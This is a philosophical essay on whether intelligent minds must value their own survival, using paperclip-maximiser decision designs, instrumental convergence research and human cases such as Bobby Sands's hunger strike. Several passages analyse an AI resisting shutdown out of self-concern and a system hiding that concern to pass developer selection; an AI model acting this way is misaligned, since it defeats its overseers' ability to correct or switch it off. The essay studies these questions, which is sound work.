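The paperclip maker has two options. With option X, it uses up the wire in the warehouse, makes 1,000 clips and survives. With option Y, it also feeds its own steel frame into the machine, which brings the total to 1,500 clips but destroys the paperclip maker. In one version of the story, it can make another 10,000 clips later if it survives. In the other, it will never find any more wire.

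| Design | How the agent chooses | 10,000 more clips ahead | No more clips ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survival as a means only | It counts clips and nothing else | X | Y |
| Weighted sum | It counts clips and adds a bonus worth *w* clips if it survives | X, for any positive *w* | Y if *w* is below 500, X if *w* is above 500 |
| Survival strictly first | It takes the option with the best chance of survival and uses clips to break ties | X | X |
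| Minimum chance of survival | It rejects any option with less than a 95 per cent chance of survival, then makes as many clips as it can | X | X |

When they have plenty of work left, all four agents choose X, so an observer couldn't tell which of them valued survival for its own sake. Their choices differ only when they have little left to do.

Most writers on AI risk assume that an AI would value survival only as a means to its other goals. Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. The best-known example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's robot, which can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist who made the same point before Bostrom, called tendencies like self-protection "basic drives" of advanced AI. Bostrom avoids the word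 "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and might resist. Most people have good reason to fill in their tax returns without having a drive to do it.

If the paperclip maker values survival only as a means, survival is worth the number of extra clips it leads to. The maker chooses X if it expects to make more than 500 clips later. It doesn't have to be certain of making any, because a 6 per cent chance of making 10,000 clips is worth 600.

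The weighted sum changes this very little. Let *F* be the number of clips the agent expects to make in future if it survives, and let *w* be the value it places on survival, measured in clips. It chooses X when *F* + *w* is more than 500, whereas an agent that values only clips chooses X when *F* is more than 500. If *w* is 100, the two choose differently only when *F* is between 400 and 500. If *w* is a thousandth of a clip, they will almost never differ, although only one of them values its survival for its own sake.

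A weighted sum therefore excludes only agents that are indifferent to their own survival (*w* = 0) or would prefer not to survive (*w* < 0). An enactivist could insist on a minimum value of *w*, but this would only limit how much an agent would sacrifice for its other goals, which could still be anything. Even an agent that values its survival at a million clips will run a one-in-a-million risk of destruction to make two more clips.

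Suppose survival comes strictly first, and the wire machine has a one-in-a-billion chance of electrocuting the agent. If sitting in a corner is even slightly safer, the agent will sit in the corner, however many clips it could have made. Clips matter only when two options offer exactly the same chance of survival, which will hardly ever happen. Bostrom allows that a goal may not belong to an agent unless it is connected to how the agent makes decisions, and this agent's desire for paperclips barely affects its decisions. The same would be true of almost any other goal ranked below survival.

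This is the only one of the four designs that would seriously weaken the orthogonality thesis, but the enactive argument gives little reason to expect it. Living things often take risks for other ends. Pacific salmon swim upriver to spawn and then die, and people sometimes give their lives for a cause. If living things don't give strict priority to their own survival, it is hard to see why intelligence would require it.

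A minimum chance of survival is more moderate. The agent rejects Y, but it gives no weight to extra safety once an option passes the 95 per cent test, so it would accept a 4 per cent risk of destruction to make one more clip. The minimum would have to apply to longer periods, because an agent that took a 5 per cent risk every day would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 100 days. The agent would also need a rule for emergencies in which no option passes, such as a warehouse fire. But the design is compatible with nearly any final goal, except those that the agent can achieve only by taking forbidden risks.

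### Can concern be one term in a sum?

An enactivist is likely to object that writing *w* into a formula gives the agent a preference about survival, not concern. Hunger changes what an animal notices and which dangers seem worth facing, rather than just giving it one more number to add up. On this view, concern is part of how the whole creature works, and a designer can't produce it by adding a bonus to a system that would work just as well without one.

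Fourie (2025) makes a related distinction in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, although the paper is about AI safety and does not defend enactivism. Aristotle thought that natural things have a source of change within themselves, while the ends of artefacts come from the people who make and use them. An oak grows and feeds itself because that is its nature, whereas a bed is for sleeping on because somebody made it for that purpose. If the bed burns, it does so because it is made of wood, not because it is a bed.

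Fourie thinks AI systems are like the bed in this respect. He explains their self-preservation with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, in which something is necessary because a given end requires it. A machine has to stay in working order if it is to go on making paperclips. Apart from that goal, nothing about the machine requires it to survive.

This may be a good description of a paperclip maker with a survival bonus, but it leaves the enactivist with a dilemma. If concern is a final goal, some rule describes how much of its other goals an agent would give up for it, even if that rule is much more complicated than a sum. If concern is part of what makes it possible to have goals, the enactive requirement doesn't even add survival to the agent's final goals.

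The enactivist could reply that this machinery can support only certain goals. That would limit orthogonality, but we would need to know which goals it excludes and why. The example of hunger doesn't help, since a hungry person may want to eat so she can get back to writing a novel or planning a robbery.

### Does the agent need self-concern before it can reason about survival?

Another enactive reply concerns agents that value survival only as a means. To work out that survival is useful, the paperclip maker has to notice that it could break down, recognize that it would then make fewer clips, and ignore thousands of irrelevant facts. An agent that can do this is already good at picking out what is relevant. If that ability depends on self-concern, the agent must have had self-concern before it could discover any reason to protect itself.

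This looks like Dreyfus's regress of contexts, but it stops after one step. Something has to be relevant to the agent before it starts reasoning, and the regress would be endless only if the agent also had to reason its way to that initial relevance. A bacterium never had to work out that sugar was useful, because natural selection had already given it receptors for sugar. A designer could likewise make a paperclip maker that responds to a low battery before it knows what batteries are for.

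The argument shows that a value an agent arrives at by reasoning can't be what made its reasoning possible. So a defender of orthogonality can't claim that paperclip makers will acquire the self-concern that enactivists require just by noticing that survival is useful. But the argument doesn't show that an agent has to start from self-concern, rather than from an interest in paperclips or a general curiosity. For that, the enactivist has to assume that concern is fundamentally self-concern, which is the third premise of the argument from relevance. The reply also has no force against the other three designs, in which survival matters from the beginning.

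*Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought* offers a different reason to think that reasoning about means depends on more than a bare goal. It defends the view that agents must think of their final ends as intrinsically good to specify means to them successfully. This is plausible for an end like having a good holiday, since nobody could plan one without some idea of what makes a holiday good. It is less obvious for an end like making 1,000 clips, which leaves fewer details to fill in. But even if the view is right about every end, the agent only has to think of the end itself as good. A paperclip maker would have to see something good in paperclips, but it could do that without seeing anything good in its own survival.

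### Would most agents protect themselves anyway?

If nearly every capable agent would protect itself as a means to its other goals, the enactive requirement that it also value survival for its own sake would seldom change what it did. The requirement matters more if those instrumental reasons are weak, so people who doubt that AI systems would protect themselves by default should expect adding self-concern to make more difference.

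Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain instrumental goals, including survival, are useful across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests this by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we don't know. He represents her desires by assigning a random number to each way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy her more. Each number is drawn independently, has the same average, and is as likely to be a given distance above that average as below it.

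Suppose Sia has a single choice between an action that keeps her alive and one that destroys her. Every set of desires that favours survival has an equally likely opposite, in which whatever was better than average is worse than average by the same amount. The opposite set favours destruction, so the chance that Sia prefers survival is exactly one half. The same is true of any other choice between two actions with different expected consequences.

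One objection is that survival is useful because of what an agent can do later, so one-off choices are unlikely to reveal its value. Gallow has replied that these were only the easy cases, and that he went on to consider sequences of choices. He does find some biases in those. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for any one of four others, and she cares only about which prize she gets. Today's prize has only a one in five chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait. More generally, agents with random desires tend to favour actions that leave more choices for later, and in many cases they also tend to favour keeping their present desires.

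Gallow denies that preferring more choices amounts to preferring survival. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she faces the same decision again. Since playing can lead to many further choices and the safe option leads to none, she is much more likely to play if her desires are random.

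The example does separate the two preferences, but only because the safe option gives Sia nothing more to decide. Outside games like this one, an agent usually gets to make more choices by staying alive. Sia is also very unlike a paperclip maker because her desires are random. She is as likely as not to prefer a world with 1,000 clips and a green door to one with 11,000 clips and a blue door. Gallow calculates what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its goals. When we know that it wants paperclips, we can work out what its survival is worth.

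Gallow argues, more usefully, that something can be valuable to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Similarly, if the paperclip maker expects to make 10,000 more clips, a repair that removes a 1 per cent chance of breaking down is worth 100 clips to it. If the repair uses enough wire for 300 clips, it will skip the repair. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to formal results about agents that like to keep their options open. Humans like to keep their options open too, but it doesn't follow that they would cause a catastrophe to do so.

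In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He describes an agent's situation as the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. A dead agent can't do anything, so death leaves it with only one lottery. If a living agent can get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival offers everything that death does and usually more. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely to choose survival than death. If survival also extends the set of available lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

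Tarsney admits that this involves some idealisation, as the choice between X and Y shows. A living paperclip maker can't get the results of Y by doing nothing, because the extra 500 clips are made from its own frame. Most real choices involve trade-offs like this, and Tarsney shows that no measure of power can predict how agents with unknown goals would make all of them.

His proof compares two kinds of power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, which leaves the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. The other option lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the rest with 1/6 each. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one should rule out the bad one, which guarantees that it is satisfied. If only one outcome would make the agent happy, it should raise the chance of that one, because 1/2 is better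 than 1/3. So we can't say which option gives an agent more of the power it would want unless we know how many of the outcomes would satisfy it.

An agent's other goals can also outweigh its reasons for surviving. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. Suppose the paperclip maker also values doing what its owner says, and obeying an order to switch itself off is worth as much to it as making 20,000 clips. It will obey the order even if staying on would let it make 10,000 more clips.

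### What if it stops wanting paperclips?

Survival is useful to the paperclip maker only if it keeps making clips. If it will lose interest in paperclips overnight, it will never make the 10,000 clips, so it should choose Y. Bostrom therefore expects agents to protect their final goals from change, and considers this in a sense even more fundamental than protecting themselves.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), people are instrumentally rational insofar as they adopt suitable means to their ends. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't break this rule by abandoning an end, because it hasn't yet failed to achieve the end before abandoning it, and afterwards the end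 is no longer its own.

In a critic's version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She knows this but doesn't press it. According to Southan and colleagues, she is never instrumentally irrational, because on the second day she no longer wants the wall to be blue. The critic answers that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and is refusing to take a step she knows is necessary for getting one.

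The critic seems to be right, at least about the paperclip maker. It wants as many clips as possible over all of time, not just while it still wants them, so it can see that abandoning its goal would be a bad idea. Southan and colleagues could describe an agent less attached to its goals, and they don't claim that AI systems will in fact abandon theirs. They argue about what instrumental rationality alone requires.

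An agent that values survival only as a means has no reason to survive once it has completed or lost its other goals, but an agent that values survival for its own sake still does.

### Which copy is the agent?

Arguments about survival also depend on what would happen without the agent. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) argues that Bostrom's case needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. On one kind of account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some alternative would, but we have to specify the alternative. Suppose that if the paperclip maker destroyed itself, its owner would buy a replacement that could make 9,800 of the remaining 10,000 clips. Option X now leads to 11,000 clips in total and option Y to 11,300. The agent should therefore destroy itself, even though it has as much work ahead of it as before.

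A software agent's replacement could be an exact copy. Bostrom notes that an agent that can duplicate itself or move to another body may have little instrumental reason to preserve any particular body. He imagines a population of such agents swapping memories and skills so freely that it resembles a "functional soup" more than a society of separate people. We might then have to track final goals, which he calls "teleological threads", instead of bodies or personalities.

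Suppose the paperclip maker has a backup that could do the remaining work, and it values its own survival at 1,000 clips. Option X is worth 12,000 clips, including the 1,000 for survival. If only the original's survival counts, option Y is worth 11,500 and the agent chooses X. If the backup counts as the same agent, Y is worth 12,500, so the agent chooses Y and feeds itself into the machine. The requirement that every capable mind value its own survival doesn't determine which option it will choose.

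If the self is a teleological thread, a paperclip maker survives as long as something goes on wanting paperclips. Requiring an intelligent agent to value its own survival would then hardly limit which goals it could have.

Enactivists would probably say that an agent with backups isn't precarious and so has no real self-concern. But backups can be destroyed too, and such an agent differs less from living things than it seems to. When *E. coli* reproduces, it splits into two cells, and it isn't obvious which one is the original. If a bacterium can have a stake in its survival without a clear fact about which later cell it will be, it isn't clear why software couldn't.

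### Would competition produce self-concern?

Perhaps capable minds would come to value their own survival even if intelligence doesn't require it. Agents that protect themselves tend to last longer, so after enough competition most of the survivors would be good at protecting themselves. This would support only a tendency, but a strong enough tendency might matter more in practice than which goals are possible.

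The British philosopher Nick Land is associated with an ambitious version of this idea. On his view, competition turns what Omohundro called drives from means to some arbitrary goal into goals themselves, and the minds that win are those that pursue greater intelligence for its own sake. People who argue in this way can accept that a paperclip maximiser is possible but doubt that it would do well against rivals, because it has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. A rival that simply wants to become more capable avoids this work. Even a small disadvantage could matter in a long competition. If the two start as equals and the rival gains 1 per cent on the paperclip maker every year, it will be about 2.7 times as powerful after a century.

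It is unclear whether the rival avoids this disadvantage. An agent that wants to survive has to decide what counts as surviving each time it redesigns itself, and this may be harder than recognising a paperclip. The paperclip maker can also put off making clips and compete in exactly the same way as its rival until it is safe. Competition favours agents for what they do, so it would give neither much advantage if both did the same things. A built-in concern for survival would help mainly when an agent had no time to reason, or reasoned badly.

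Competition can even work against self-concern. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, but stinging persists because it protects the colony, which contains the bee's relatives. A group of identical software agents could go further, with each agent readily sacrificing itself whenever that helped the group, and might defeat a group whose members all insisted on surviving. Selection would then favour the survival of the group or its shared goal, even though the agents cared very little about themselves.

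Who does the selecting also matters. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* restates an argument from a paper its author wrote earlier with Simon Friedrich. That paper replied to a doom scenario from Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and argued that we shouldn't expect AI systems to become selfish unless we leave them to evolve by blind natural selection. Deliberate selection can produce very different results. Farmers have bred some turkeys so heavy that they can't mate without help, and these birds are numerous only because people want to eat them. Developers can similarly keep the systems that are useful and discard those that resist control. This works only if developers can tell the two apart, and a system that hid its self-concern well enough might pass for a useful one.

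### Narrower but not kinder

If every highly intelligent mind had to care about its own survival, that restriction may be less reassuring than it seems, because it would rule out some agents that people might very much like to build. *Existential Indifference* (2026), for example, proposes a superintelligence that places no value on continuing to exist. Its designers would also prevent it from treating its own existence as something its plans could change, so that it couldn't conclude that survival was useful for some other goal. The aim is to remove the selfish motive for deceiving people.

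A highly intelligent mind could still have nearly any harmful goal, because even one that wanted to torture people would meet the requirement if it also wanted to survive.

Self-concern could make some of these minds more dangerous. If the wire runs out for good and the owner comes to switch off the paperclip maker, an agent that values only clips has no reason to resist, but one that also values its survival as much as 1,000 clips will resist unless it would lose more by resisting than its survival is worth to it.

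However, an agent that wants to survive has something to lose, so people can bargain with it. Keeping it running might be a small concession in return for its cooperation, and the threat of switching it off gives its owner some control. This works only if the agent will trade some safety for other things and is weak enough for our threats to matter.

If the agent always puts its survival ahead of making paperclips, bargaining with it is much harder. It would see anyone who could conceivably switch it off as a risk, and no number of paperclips would persuade it to accept even a tiny risk that it could safely remove. This is the kind of self-concern that would most weaken the orthogonality thesis, and also the kind we should least want a superintelligence to have.

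## Human beings: shared needs and many final values

People are the only undisputed example of minds that are both precarious and generally intelligent. They die after a few days without water, and almost all adults can cope with situations nobody prepared them for. If precariousness determined what such minds could want, we would expect people to want much the same things.

Shared needs don't seem to determine what people ultimately value. Some people refuse food until they die, and some give their lives for a country or a religion. Ascetics spend decades eating as little as they can. Many couples choose not to have children. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős owned little more than he could fit in a suitcase, and spent most of his adult life travelling from colleague to colleague to prove theorems with them. All these people need food, warmth and sleep, so a defender of the orthogonality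 thesis can argue that shared needs place almost no limits on final goals.

Of these examples, only the people who knowingly die for something show that another goal can outweigh survival. Choosing to be childless goes against what natural selection favours, but self-concern is about one's own survival, and a childless woman may look after herself very carefully. An ascetic usually eats enough to stay alive, so he has learned to live with his needs without putting anything above his life. Erdős kept himself alive too, but he didn't value theorems as a way to get food, so his life counts against the extreme view that everything of value to an organism gets its value from metabolism.

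### A hunger strike and the four premises

On 1 March 1981 Bobby Sands, a member of the Irish Republican Army, stopped eating in the Maze Prison in Northern Ireland. He and his fellow prisoners wanted the British government to stop treating them as ordinary criminals. Their demands included the right to wear their own clothes and to refuse prison work. He took only water and salt, and died after 66 days. Nine more men starved to death before the strike ended in October.

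The strike illustrates the first premise of the argument from relevance, that general intelligence requires being able to pick out what is relevant in open-ended situations. Four days after Sands stopped eating, the Member of Parliament for Fermanagh and South Tyrone died suddenly. His death had nothing to do with food or prison clothes, but Sands's supporters saw that Sands could stand for the empty seat. He won it in April, which brought the strike far more attention.

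According to the second premise, only an agent with concerns of its own can do this. Sands and his supporters had such concerns, so their case fits the premise but doesn't test it. To test it, we would need somebody who ran such a campaign equally well without caring about anything.

The third premise, that concern is at bottom self-concern, is harder to apply. Sands's body kept maintaining itself by burning its fat and then its muscle, as a starving body does. In the diary he kept for the first 17 days, he admitted to craving brown bread, butter, cheese and honey. So his need for food persisted despite his political goal, and it still made food stand out to him, as an enactivist would expect. But that need did not produce the goal.

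The remaining premise is that self-concern limits an agent's final goals. Sands would presumably have preferred to live and have the government meet his demands. A hunger strike puts pressure on a government only if people believe that the striker values his life, because otherwise he isn't giving anything up. The case therefore fits the view that every capable mind has survival among its final goals, but only if other goals can outweigh it.

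An enactivist might point out that starvation eventually destroys a person's intelligence too. Hunger strikers become confused and lose consciousness before they die, so a mind that stops maintaining itself won't stay capable for long. But this only limits how long someone can pursue a goal at the body's expense, and Sands had time to win an election during his hunger strike. The limit also applies equally to every goal that requires starving.

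### What people say they value

Hunger strikers are rare, and most people's values might be much more alike. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) looked for agreement between nations by asking people to rate 56 or 57 values, such as honesty, wealth and pleasure, as guiding principles in their own lives. The scale ran from −1 (opposed to the person's principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). They then grouped most of these values into ten broader types.

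Their main data came from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, ranging from 170 adults in Jerusalem to 3,120 people in Finland. They compared the results with those from about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 students in 54.

In the 13 nations, benevolence, which includes helpfulness, honesty and loyalty, ranked first on average. Self-direction tied for second with universalism, which includes social justice and equality. Security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power followed, in that order.

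Most nations came close to this order. Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's ratings with the average ratings of the other nations. The mean correlation was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. It was 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students. The African nations matched less closely, with means of 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students, and every black African sample rated conformity above all other types.

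These correlations are high, but they compare national averages. If half the people in each of two towns love opera and hate football, and the other half have the opposite tastes, the towns will have identical averages even though many neighbours disagree about both. Schwartz and Bardi themselves say that individuals within a society have quite different priorities.

The agreement they found also has little to do with staying alive. Security is probably the closest of the ten types to self-preservation, and it came fourth. This doesn't show that people care more about honesty than about survival, because few people would think to call staying alive a guiding principle. But Schwartz and Bardi explain the order mainly by what groups need. Above all, people have to cooperate with those close to them. They also have to be willing to work and solve problems. Finally, they need to satisfy some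 of their own desires, provided this doesn't undermine the group.

### What people call good

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies from six regions of the world instead of questionnaires. They searched 3,460 paragraphs for signs that people regarded any of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour as morally good or bad. They found 962 such signs, and in 961 of them people regarded the behaviour as good.

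The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where one ethnographer reported that people admired anyone who stole openly, because it showed that he wasn't afraid of the owners. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk indicated that people there approved of respecting property.

| Behaviour | Societies, out of 60, with evidence that people called it good |
| --- | --- |
| Respecting other people's property | 54 |
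| Helping kin | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 |

The lower numbers don't mean that the other societies disapproved. Ethnographers were usually writing about something else and often didn't mention the behaviour. The researchers also used a strict definition of dividing disputed resources, which left out ordinary sharing.

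Curry and colleagues recorded whether people approved of a behaviour, but not how important they thought it was. Their impression was that societies ranked the seven behaviours differently, and that some seemed to put family before the wider group while others did the reverse. In a published comment on the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom mentions utilitarian friends who give kinship no special moral weight, and communities of anarchists who would reject deference to superiors. So individuals and small groups can reject a moral rule that the societies around them accept.

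Some of the behaviour people agree in praising is dangerous. The researchers count putting yourself at risk to help others as bravery, and going to war to defend your group as helping it. They quote one ethnographer who describes an ideal of self-sacrifice in battle among the Maasai of East Africa. If these morals really are universal, people everywhere think a person should sometimes put his own survival second.

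### Can a questionnaire find a final goal?

Someone who rates wealth highly may want money for its own sake or to pay for her daughter's education, and the rating is the same either way. To find out whether wealth is a final goal for her, we would have to know whether she would still want it if it led to nothing else. She may not know this herself, because people rarely face such a choice.

Schwartz and Bardi consider the simpler worry that people only pay lip service to the values they rate highly. They cite studies in which ratings from the same questionnaire were related, as predicted, to how people voted, what they bought and which occupations they chose. In Finland and Israel, people who were keen to make a good impression were no more likely than others to call values important. The ratings therefore seem to be related to how people live. But an instrumental goal can affect a vote or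 choice of career as much as a final one.

The questionnaire also can't record a goal that isn't on its list, such as counting sand for its own sake. Researchers in 18 countries added up to six values that mattered in their own cultures, and none introduced a new kind of motive. This is good evidence that the ten types cover most of what cultures recognise as values, but poor evidence about individuals with unusual goals.

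Moral approval is even less closely tied to final goals. A coward can sincerely admire courage, and a thief may think stealing is wrong. Curry and colleagues also cite World Values Survey answers from more than 65 societies as evidence that people widely approve of helping kin, but many people who approve of it neglect their relatives.

These studies suggest that people tend to give similar answers about what is important and good, but they don't establish that all people share any final goal. What someone will give up for something usually tells us more about whether he wants it for its own sake than his answers do, and a hunger strike is an unusually clear test.

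### Near neighbours among possible minds

Even the differences between Sands and other people may be small compared with the range of all possible minds, in which Bostrom says human minds form a small and fairly tight cluster. He compares the political philosopher Hannah Arendt with Benny Hill, a British comedian famous for bawdy slapstick. He thinks their personalities seem vastly different to us only because we are used to comparing people with other people. Their brains had the same types of neuron in the same layers, and someone who saw them side by side might not be able to tell which was whose.

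If human minds occupy only a small part of the space of possible minds, the variety among them is very weak evidence that possible minds can want almost anything.

But the cluster doesn't give enactivists much support either. Human minds may be alike because intelligence requires a mind of this kind, or because we share ancestors. Curry and colleagues faced a similar difficulty, known as Galton's problem. Societies borrow from one another, so 60 societies with the same rule may not be 60 independent pieces of evidence that people need the rule. Similarly, our whole species may count as a single piece of evidence about what intelligence requires.

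Human examples can also refute the constitutive objection more easily than they can support it. Sands alone shows that survival need not come first, however much he resembled the rest of us, but even billions of people who put it first would not show that every possible mind must.

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) give a more detailed account of what human beings have in common. They suggest that human values consist of mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian part, they use seven emotional systems from Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven's work on the brain: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The circuits for these systems are concentrated deep below the cortex, in regions that differ less between species than the cortex does.

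Sarma and Hay accept the orthogonality thesis. They think an AI that learns human values by watching people should start with a reasonable first guess about those values, and that mammalian emotions might provide one. Their only reservation is that a system's goal affects which abilities it needs. A program for sorting family photographs, for example, needs computer vision but not algebra.

They also suggest that many disagreements about values might disappear if we looked for the desires behind them. Suppose one friend wants Indian food and the other Italian. If the first really wants something spicy and the second really wants noodles, they can both be happy in a Thai restaurant.

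Explaining different desires as forms of one more general desire works for some disagreements, but not for a man who wants lasagne made to his grandmother's recipe. We would have to assume that the more general desire is the real one. Described generally enough, Arendt and Hill both enjoyed seeking. But so would a machine that enjoyed finding new beaches on which to count sand, so agreement at this level does little to limit final goals.

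The list also fits poorly with the premise that concern is fundamentally self-concern. Fear protects the animal that feels it, but care is mainly for offspring and other loved ones, and a young animal feels panic or grief when separated from those who look after it. Sarma and Hay describe seeking as a system that enables the others, as when a mother searches for food for her young. In mammals, concern for others seems to be about as basic as concern for oneself. Where care came from doesn't determine what it is about, so an enactivist couldn't defend the premise just by saying that care evolved because it helped genes survive.

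Cats presumably have all seven systems too, but they don't go on hunger strike for a cause, as some people do. If Sarma and Hay are right, people began with much the same values as other mammals, and intelligence and culture gave them many more things to live and die for. This doesn't suggest that more intelligence leaves a mind with fewer possible goals.

### When a motive outlives its purpose

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. It gave our ancestors simpler motives that usually had this effect, rather than a desire to have as many descendants as possible. These motives are examples of what Campbell called vicarious selectors. Sexual desire worked well because sex often led to babies, and for most of history people had no reliable way to prevent this.

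Modern contraception lets people satisfy their desire for sex while deliberately preventing reproduction, the result that explains why they have the desire. They aren't mistaken about what they want, because they never wanted sex only as a way of having children.

Two things make this kind of separation possible. Natural selection works on what happened to past generations, so it can't adjust a motive to an invention that doesn't exist yet. And once people understand how a motive is connected with its usual result, they can find ways to satisfy the motive without producing the result. A bacterium swims towards saccharin only if someone else puts it there, but people worked out how to make saccharin, so their intelligence helped to separate the motive from its original function.

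A taste for sugar is a better example than contraception of a motive that no longer helps people survive. It once helped people get enough energy but now gives many of them diabetes. Contraception separates the desire for sex from reproduction rather than from survival, and avoiding pregnancy may even make a woman's life safer.

As far as natural selection is concerned, though, an animal's own survival matters only because of what it does for the animal's genes. Curry and colleagues describe the theory of kin selection, according to which genes for helping relatives can spread if the benefit to copies of those genes outweighs the cost. The usual formula is that helping can evolve when

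*r* × *b* > *c*

where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the cost to the helper. Full siblings have an *r* of 1/2. If someone dies to save three siblings who would otherwise have died, and each life counts as 1, the benefit is 1.5 and the cost is 1. Selection could therefore favour a willingness to die for them. The desire to stay alive would then be one evolved motive among several, and it could lose to another without anything having gone wrong.

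Examples like contraception can prove only a limited point, because people who use it still want sex, just as people who use sweeteners still want sweet things. These are ordinary animal desires with an unusual result. The loss of a craving's original function does not by itself lead anyone to want a proof in number theory.

### Did culture choose the goals?

People aren't born with such unusual goals as proving theorems or dying for Ireland, and mostly learn them from one another. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that parents, teachers and leaders encourage values that help a group to function and discourage those that don't. If culture largely determines which values people adopt, the variety of human goals may show only how culture can shape an animal that has needs. It would be weaker evidence about a mind that had never belonged to a culture.

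This is a good reason not to argue directly from Erdős to a solitary machine. But the importance of culture is also a problem for enactivists. Jaeger and colleagues hold that a motive imposed from outside can at best mimic a true internal one, and cultures impose motives from outside all the time. In one set of data that Curry and colleagues cite, 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge. A young man from such a culture might risk his life to kill his uncle's murderer. Other people taught him to want this, but it would be odd to say he was only imitating somebody who wanted revenge.

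An enactivist could answer that culture works through praise, shame and affection, so it can give motives only to a creature that already cares about something. That is probably true of people. But it makes self-concern at most a starting point, from which others can lead a person to very different final goals, including ones that will get that person killed.

### Practices instead of final goals

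The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* argues that rational people don't have final goals, and that their actions are rational because they fit into practices. A practice is a network of actions, habits of acting, standards and resources that sustains and develops itself. Mathematics, friendship and athletics are examples. If this is right, Erdős has no final goal that would give him a place on Bostrom's graph.

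The main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's attempt to say what makes mathematics good. Work can be good in many ways, such as being elegant, rigorous or useful, and Tao notices that work with one of these qualities tends to lead to work with the others. The best work also builds on earlier achievements and makes later ones possible. Good mathematics therefore tends to produce more good mathematics, which the essay compares to a healthy tiger doing the things that will keep it healthy for the next five minutes.

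The essay's slogan for this is "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician wants there to be more good mathematics, and she promotes it by doing good mathematics herself. Someone who only wanted to maximise the amount might do better by becoming a billionaire and paying other people to do it.

For virtues such as kindness, the essay turns the slogan into a rough formula. In simplified notation, the value of an action *a* is

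*V*(*a*) = *f*(kindness of *a*) + *g*(expected kindness of the agent's later actions, given *a*)

Both *f* and *g* have upper limits, and the limit on *g* is lower. Suppose *f* ranges from 0 to 10 and *g* from 0 to 3. A very kind action might score 9 for itself and 1 for its effects on later kindness, for a total of 10. A cruel action that scores 2 for itself can't total more than 5, however much kindness it would lead to. The agent will accept a slightly less kind action for the sake of being kinder in future, but it won't do something terrible.

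This seems a better description of the way many people care about their work or their friends than maximising a quantity is. But it doesn't clearly conflict with Bostrom's thesis. Erdős did mathematics for its own sake, so it was one of his final goals, even if the goal wasn't to produce some separate result. The essay accepts in a footnote that one can still describe this kind of reasoning as maximising a utility function, though an unnatural-looking one. It also allows that agents that simply optimise for an outcome may be a natural type.

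The theory places one requirement on practices, which the essay calls material efficacy. Doing a practice well must normally be a good way to bring about more of it done well. This might exclude a practice that used up whatever it needed to continue, but a blood feud could meet the requirement. Each successful revenge killing gives the other family a reason to take revenge in turn, and the feud can last for generations. The Gradient acknowledges that bad ways of acting can promote themselves too, so meeting the requirement doesn't make a practice good or safe for the people who take part.

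Practices are precarious somewhat as organisms are, because a practice like mathematics would die out if nobody did it. But mathematics continued after the death of Paul Erdős, who devoted his life to it. Someone devoted to a practice may care more about keeping it going than about staying alive. So even if every concern depended on a self-sustaining process, that process need not be the agent's own body.

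### How far can the self stretch?

Enactivists could say that Sands was protecting himself, because he gave up his body to preserve his sense of himself as a political prisoner. Wearing a prison uniform would have meant accepting that he was a criminal. Similarly, a soldier's sense of who he is may include his regiment, and a mother's may include her child. This fits the Heideggerian version of concern, in which people care about being a certain kind of person.

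This is quite convincing as an account of Sands. It helps explain why clothes mattered so much to him when they made so little difference to his survival. But to use it as evidence that all concern is self-concern, we need a way to tell what belongs to a person's self before we know what he would die for. If dying for a cause is enough to prove that the cause was part of him, no sacrifice could count against the theory.

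We could look for other evidence, such as how somebody has spent his life and what makes him proud or ashamed. The theory would then predict that people sacrifice themselves only for things that are already part of who they are. Sands fits, because he had joined the IRA as a teenager. Somebody who dives into a freezing river to save a stranger is harder to explain. He may think of himself as a person who helps others, but most of the bystanders who don't dive in think of themselves that way too.

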